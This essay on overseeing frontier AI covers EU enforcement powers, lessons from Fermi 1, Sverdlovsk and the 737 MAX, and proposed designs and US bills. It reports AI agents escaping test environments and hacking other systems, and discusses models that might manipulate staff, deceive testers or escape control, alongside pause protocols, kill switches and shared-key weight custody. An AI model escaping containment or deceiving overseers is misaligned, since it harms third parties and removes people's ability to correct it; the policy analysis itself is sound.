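The European Union has powers over frontier developers that CAISSI lacks. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these existing duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

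For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, which may not be enough to change its behaviour. In the earlier invented example, testing a model for six months cost a company $4 billion and saved it $2 billion. Even if the company were certain to be fined $1.5 billion for skipping the tests, it would be $500 million better off skipping them. The threat of losing European customers could matter more than the fine.

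The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they test and contain their models.

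The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the law does not cover these incidents because it exempts research. The exemption spares developers from filing paperwork on every experiment, and its drafters probably did not expect an agent in an experiment to break into another company. The Commission could argue that a company's failure to contain its agents is evidence about how it manages the risks of the models it sells. If that argument fails in court, Europe will have very little power over the laboratories where several of the worst accidents have happened, despite its strong powers over models on the market.

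The Commission also cannot order a company to stop training a model in California. At most it can make the model less profitable. The companies are based in the United States, so its government can act against them directly. It took Fable 5 offline within hours, but it did so under an export law written for other purposes. So far, Europe's law is better suited to overseeing frontier AI.

### A regulator that wanted its industry to grow

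Governments' past failures in overseeing dangerous technologies often had little to do with a lack of knowledge. In 1954, for example, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, to both encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety.

Two years later, a group of power companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's expert advisers said they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advice confidential. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. By the early 1970s the commission's own scientists were among those questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory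 Commission.

The advisers were competent and gave their warning in time, but the officials who received it also wanted the reactor built. The same could happen in a national AI project, or in a testing center that answers to a White House determined to win a race. Congress's first remedy, as relevant as its last, was to make the advisory committee permanent in 1957 and require it to publish its reports on proposed reactors, nearly the opposite of what has happened at CAISI.

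Even after the agency was split, some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new regulator, according to the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission's record was better than its reputation, since no member of the American public died in an accident at a commercial reactor while it was in charge.

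### A leak from a secret weapons laboratory

The Soviet biological weapons programme had no shareholders and no products to sell. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from one of its military laboratories in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme who was not there but heard the story later, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that workers had removed a clogged air filter and nobody had recorded it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

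Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and the security police confiscated hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues confirmed the source by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

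Full state control did not prevent a very basic mistake, and secrecy made its consequences worse because local doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had happened. This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to move frontier AI into a guarded laboratory, because the people most at risk from an accident there might be the last to hear about it.

However, the Soviet Union was a dictatorship hiding a programme it had promised by treaty not to have. A democratic government would find it harder to keep such a secret for 13 years, and AISI disclosed its own accident within a week. The leak also does not show that a private laboratory would have been more careful. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself, but a model that had copied itself to other computers might not die out on its own.

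### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the model for Amodei's proposed rules, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

That system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A House committee concluded in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about two in five employees who did checks for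 the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on a frontier model's developer, because the people who understand the model best work there. Even if it used independent evaluators instead, it would need enough experts of its own to notice when an evaluator had missed something or the developer had changed the model after the tests.

Delegation explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS might cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The agency had the evidence and the legal power to ground the planes, but did so only after other countries had.

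The same system of delegation also has a very good safety record. From 2010 to 2024, no accident killed more than one person on a passenger jet flown by an American airline. Much of that success comes from decades of investigating crashes and near misses, and AI regulators have only a few years of incidents to study. The FAA also grounded every 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months while Boeing repaired the design. A government could similarly suspend a model that runs only in a company's data centres, but not one whose weights are already on thousands of other computers.

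## Designs meant to gain oversight without a race or a seizure of power

The Atomic Energy Commission heard its advisers' doubts about the Fermi 1 reactor and approved it anyway. Several recent designs for overseeing frontier AI are meant to prevent such overrides by giving another body, such as a board of experts, a licensing office or a group of allied governments, the power to stop the work. Each design also has to deal with rivals who continue the work and with a government that wants to go faster.

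### A government project that its own staff can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a US government AGI project less dangerous if one goes ahead. She does not say whether it should. She proposes seven safety features:

- rules that bring warnings quickly to the project's leaders
- pause protocols
- a board that can refuse permission for the most dangerous steps
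- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a geopolitics division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, including a power grab inside the project
- a programme to develop ways of checking that countries obey AI treaties
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the project's own research

Under the pause protocols, even a junior engineer could stop a training run, much as Toyota's factory workers can halt the production line. An engineer who thinks a model is trying to break out of its training environment tells a designated colleague, who stops the run without needing anyone else's approval. That colleague has no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer then has perhaps an hour to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team. If they find the threat credible, they refer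 it to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume training.

A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse the power to order a pause, but a false alarm would waste only about an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause instead of ordering one. That would be safer against sabotage, but too slow if a model could escape within minutes.

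The project would also stop at planned checkpoints: before and after pretraining, before staff use a model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each one the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Unclear evidence would therefore stop the project, whereas a regulator that has to prove danger would have to let the model through. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects long pauses. A government that set up the project to beat China would find these pauses very hard to accept.

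Engineers with less urgent worries could use a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel from outside the engineer's chain of command would have to settle the dispute, and the engineer could appeal its decision. A representative could present the case to keep the engineer anonymous, though in a small team the details might reveal who had complained.

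Whistleblower law would also need to change. It protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer who saw a 2 percent chance that the next model would deceive its testers might not be able to show a specific danger. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

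The board would consist mainly of civilian experts on AI risk, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. She points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise, for how to appoint members. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If the AI board had the same rules and needed a two-thirds vote to proceed, four members would have to agree, including at least one from outside the largest party. But if the two-thirds rule counted only sitting members, a president could leave two seats empty and proceed with three votes. Congress could prevent this by counting an empty seat as a vote against.

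The design is weakest against the president, who would command almost everyone in the project. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the kind of official Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as an auditor. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the officials. That June Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a reason. A president could also order staff to ignore the board, and secrecy might keep Congress from finding out.

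Even a board that kept its independence would protect technical control more than political control. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety questions, partly to avoid giving it too much power, and her proposal does not cover the concentration of power in the project. The board could therefore approve a perfectly obedient model that the president wanted to use to spy on opponents.

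Foreign rivals could still race against the project. The treaty-checking programme could work outside the project's secret core, perhaps at a national laboratory, and cooperate with other countries. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but until one existed, competition from those rivals would give the president a reason to overrule the board.

### Sharing the work with private companies

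Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, but their paper for Forethought sketches a centralized project with much less power. It could only pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share access to models close to its best with several private companies, which would train them further for particular uses and sell them to the public. Rules could also stop the project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in the media or lobbying politicians.

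Newspapers, courts and opposition parties could then buy AI nearly as good as the government's. Engineers at several companies would work with each model and might notice if the project had given it a secret loyalty. But Hadshar and Davidson describe the idea in only one sentence and do not say who could stop the project's own training, so the design would still need something like Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

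The companies wouldn't race to pretrain models, but they could still race to fine-tune them. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable after pretraining, so a company might give a model dangerous abilities that it lacked when the project tested it, and someone would have to test the finished products too. The companies could do their fine-tuning on the project's computers, where officials could watch and the weights would stay in one place. If each company took a copy instead, thieves would again have several targets.

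Much depends on what "close to its best" means. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restraining a leading company by making it sell the weights of models trained with ten times less effective compute than its best. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If the project followed the same rule, the companies would be a year behind when its effective compute grew tenfold every year, but only a month behind when it grew tenfold every month. A rule that let the project keep each model to itself for a year would be much weaker under monthly growth, because the project could get twelve tenfold increases ahead.

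Hadshar and Davidson raise the main objection themselves, which is that the project might ignore these limits once it had enormous power. An official could cut off the companies in a day on security grounds. By then the companies might have lost the staff and computers they would need to pretrain replacement models of their own.

Their alternative avoids that dependence. Several companies would keep training models but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one.

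### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI and Anthropic had been circulating another, but none had become law.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored its first version, along with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They took it from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act and introduced it in July, seven weeks after that draft appeared (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

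Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with a third. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

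| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the government approve a release? | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet government standards | No |
| What allows the government to block a model? | Danger from the model | Refusing approval | The commerce secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous | A court finds an imminent risk of catastrophe |
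| Who evaluates models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not those on frontier AI |

Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published in October, would make it hardest to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The first FRONTIER bill used the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but required a "foreseeable and material risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER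 Act*, 2026). The difference matters most for loss of control. If tests suggested that a model might escape within a year or two, the risk would be material, but a company could argue that it was not imminent.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm that leaving the model available could cause (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

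After its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, but a lawsuit can take months. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to prove their case to a judge within days. This would give the company a prompt hearing without making the public wait for a lawsuit to end.

The evaluators in Anthropic's draft would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In June Anthropic had suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but its draft bill would not let the Commerce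 Department set standards for them. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on company security, and with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research that FRONTIER lacked. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws.

The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. These evaluators might therefore have caught the danger in the models that broke into Hugging Face. Schiff had praised independent monitors inside companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but his bill relies on independent organisations for testing. Companies can pressure private testers, and politicians can pressure official ones, so a law could use both and require each to publish its findings.

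The SAFE draft is also the only one that directly addresses the race between American companies. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or how many resources it puts into developing them, and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Limits on resources such as computing power would be easier to check than limits on capability, but companies can also advance by finding better methods. None of the bills could bind developers in China.

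In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety organisations had asked the Senate for, at a minimum, binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting all three requests. FRONTIER falls short because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.

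The president might also veto the bill, since he has rejected a slowdown, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Even after a bill became law, a president who wanted to go faster could appoint a commerce secretary who approved every model. Licensing does not prevent this, and it gives a president another way to pressure companies he dislikes. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes how the administration already operates something close to licensing under a framework it has not published. MONITOR would at least put such a system into law, where companies and voters could see the rules.

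Provisions that other people can enforce are the most likely to survive a hostile president. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE proposal as a floor for state laws, so California could still penalise a company that the federal government had decided to leave alone. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a hospital could sue over an AI agent's break-in without asking the Commerce Department. Congress could repeal these provisions, but a president could not do so alone.

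### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Foreign governments are harder still for a president to control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving several of them a part in running a shared project. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. The United States dominated Intelsat at first and later accepted a smaller role.

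"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need the project's permission to train models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside it. This restriction would give the project a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, so that it could slow down or pause without a member overtaking it.

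The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing. Later members and large companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says this is deliberate, because the United States is more likely to join if its partners have a say in only a few important decisions.

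Those decisions, which include when to deploy a model and what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes. If only the founders' shares carried votes, as might happen at the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could pass anything without the allies' support. The summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

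Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because the median leader is less likely to want dictatorial power than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five do is less than one in a thousand. But this argument depends on each leader having one vote. Where the United States has a majority of the votes, a single president's ambitions decide the outcome, so the missing condition about founders matters a lot.

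The treaty's list of major decisions also omits starting a larger training run. A supermajority would have to agree on a safety policy for development, and that policy could limit training. If it didn't, the US government could speed up without anyone else's approval.

The allies would also have physical means of stopping the project. Half its computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each country knows one other point on the line. Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one country can't do it alone because any number of lines pass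 through a single point. With a more complicated curve, the project could require six countries to combine their parts.

These protections work better on a stored model than on one in use. A data centre needs usable weights to run a model, and engineers at an American site could copy them or disconnect the kill switch. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them, but the United States could then keep using its own chips.

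The plan is therefore weakest if the United States decides to leave. It would keep half the computers and probably the company that built the models. The allies could stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, which is a serious threat because the Dutch and Japanese governments don't answer to the US president. But chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, and a country close to superintelligence might need only months. Intelsat's members had a stronger reason to stay, because a communications network is worth more when more countries belong to it, while a country might expect AGI to be worth more if it did not have to share it.

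China would have even more reason for doubt, because it would have to trust an organisation that the United States largely controlled and that might become too powerful to punish. Countries outside the project that kept to the training limit and did not attack its members would receive some of its profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI. These terms still give China more reason to hold back than an American project would.

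Forethought published the plan as unfinished work. Its author still tentatively favours an international project but is now more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely than before to solve alignment.
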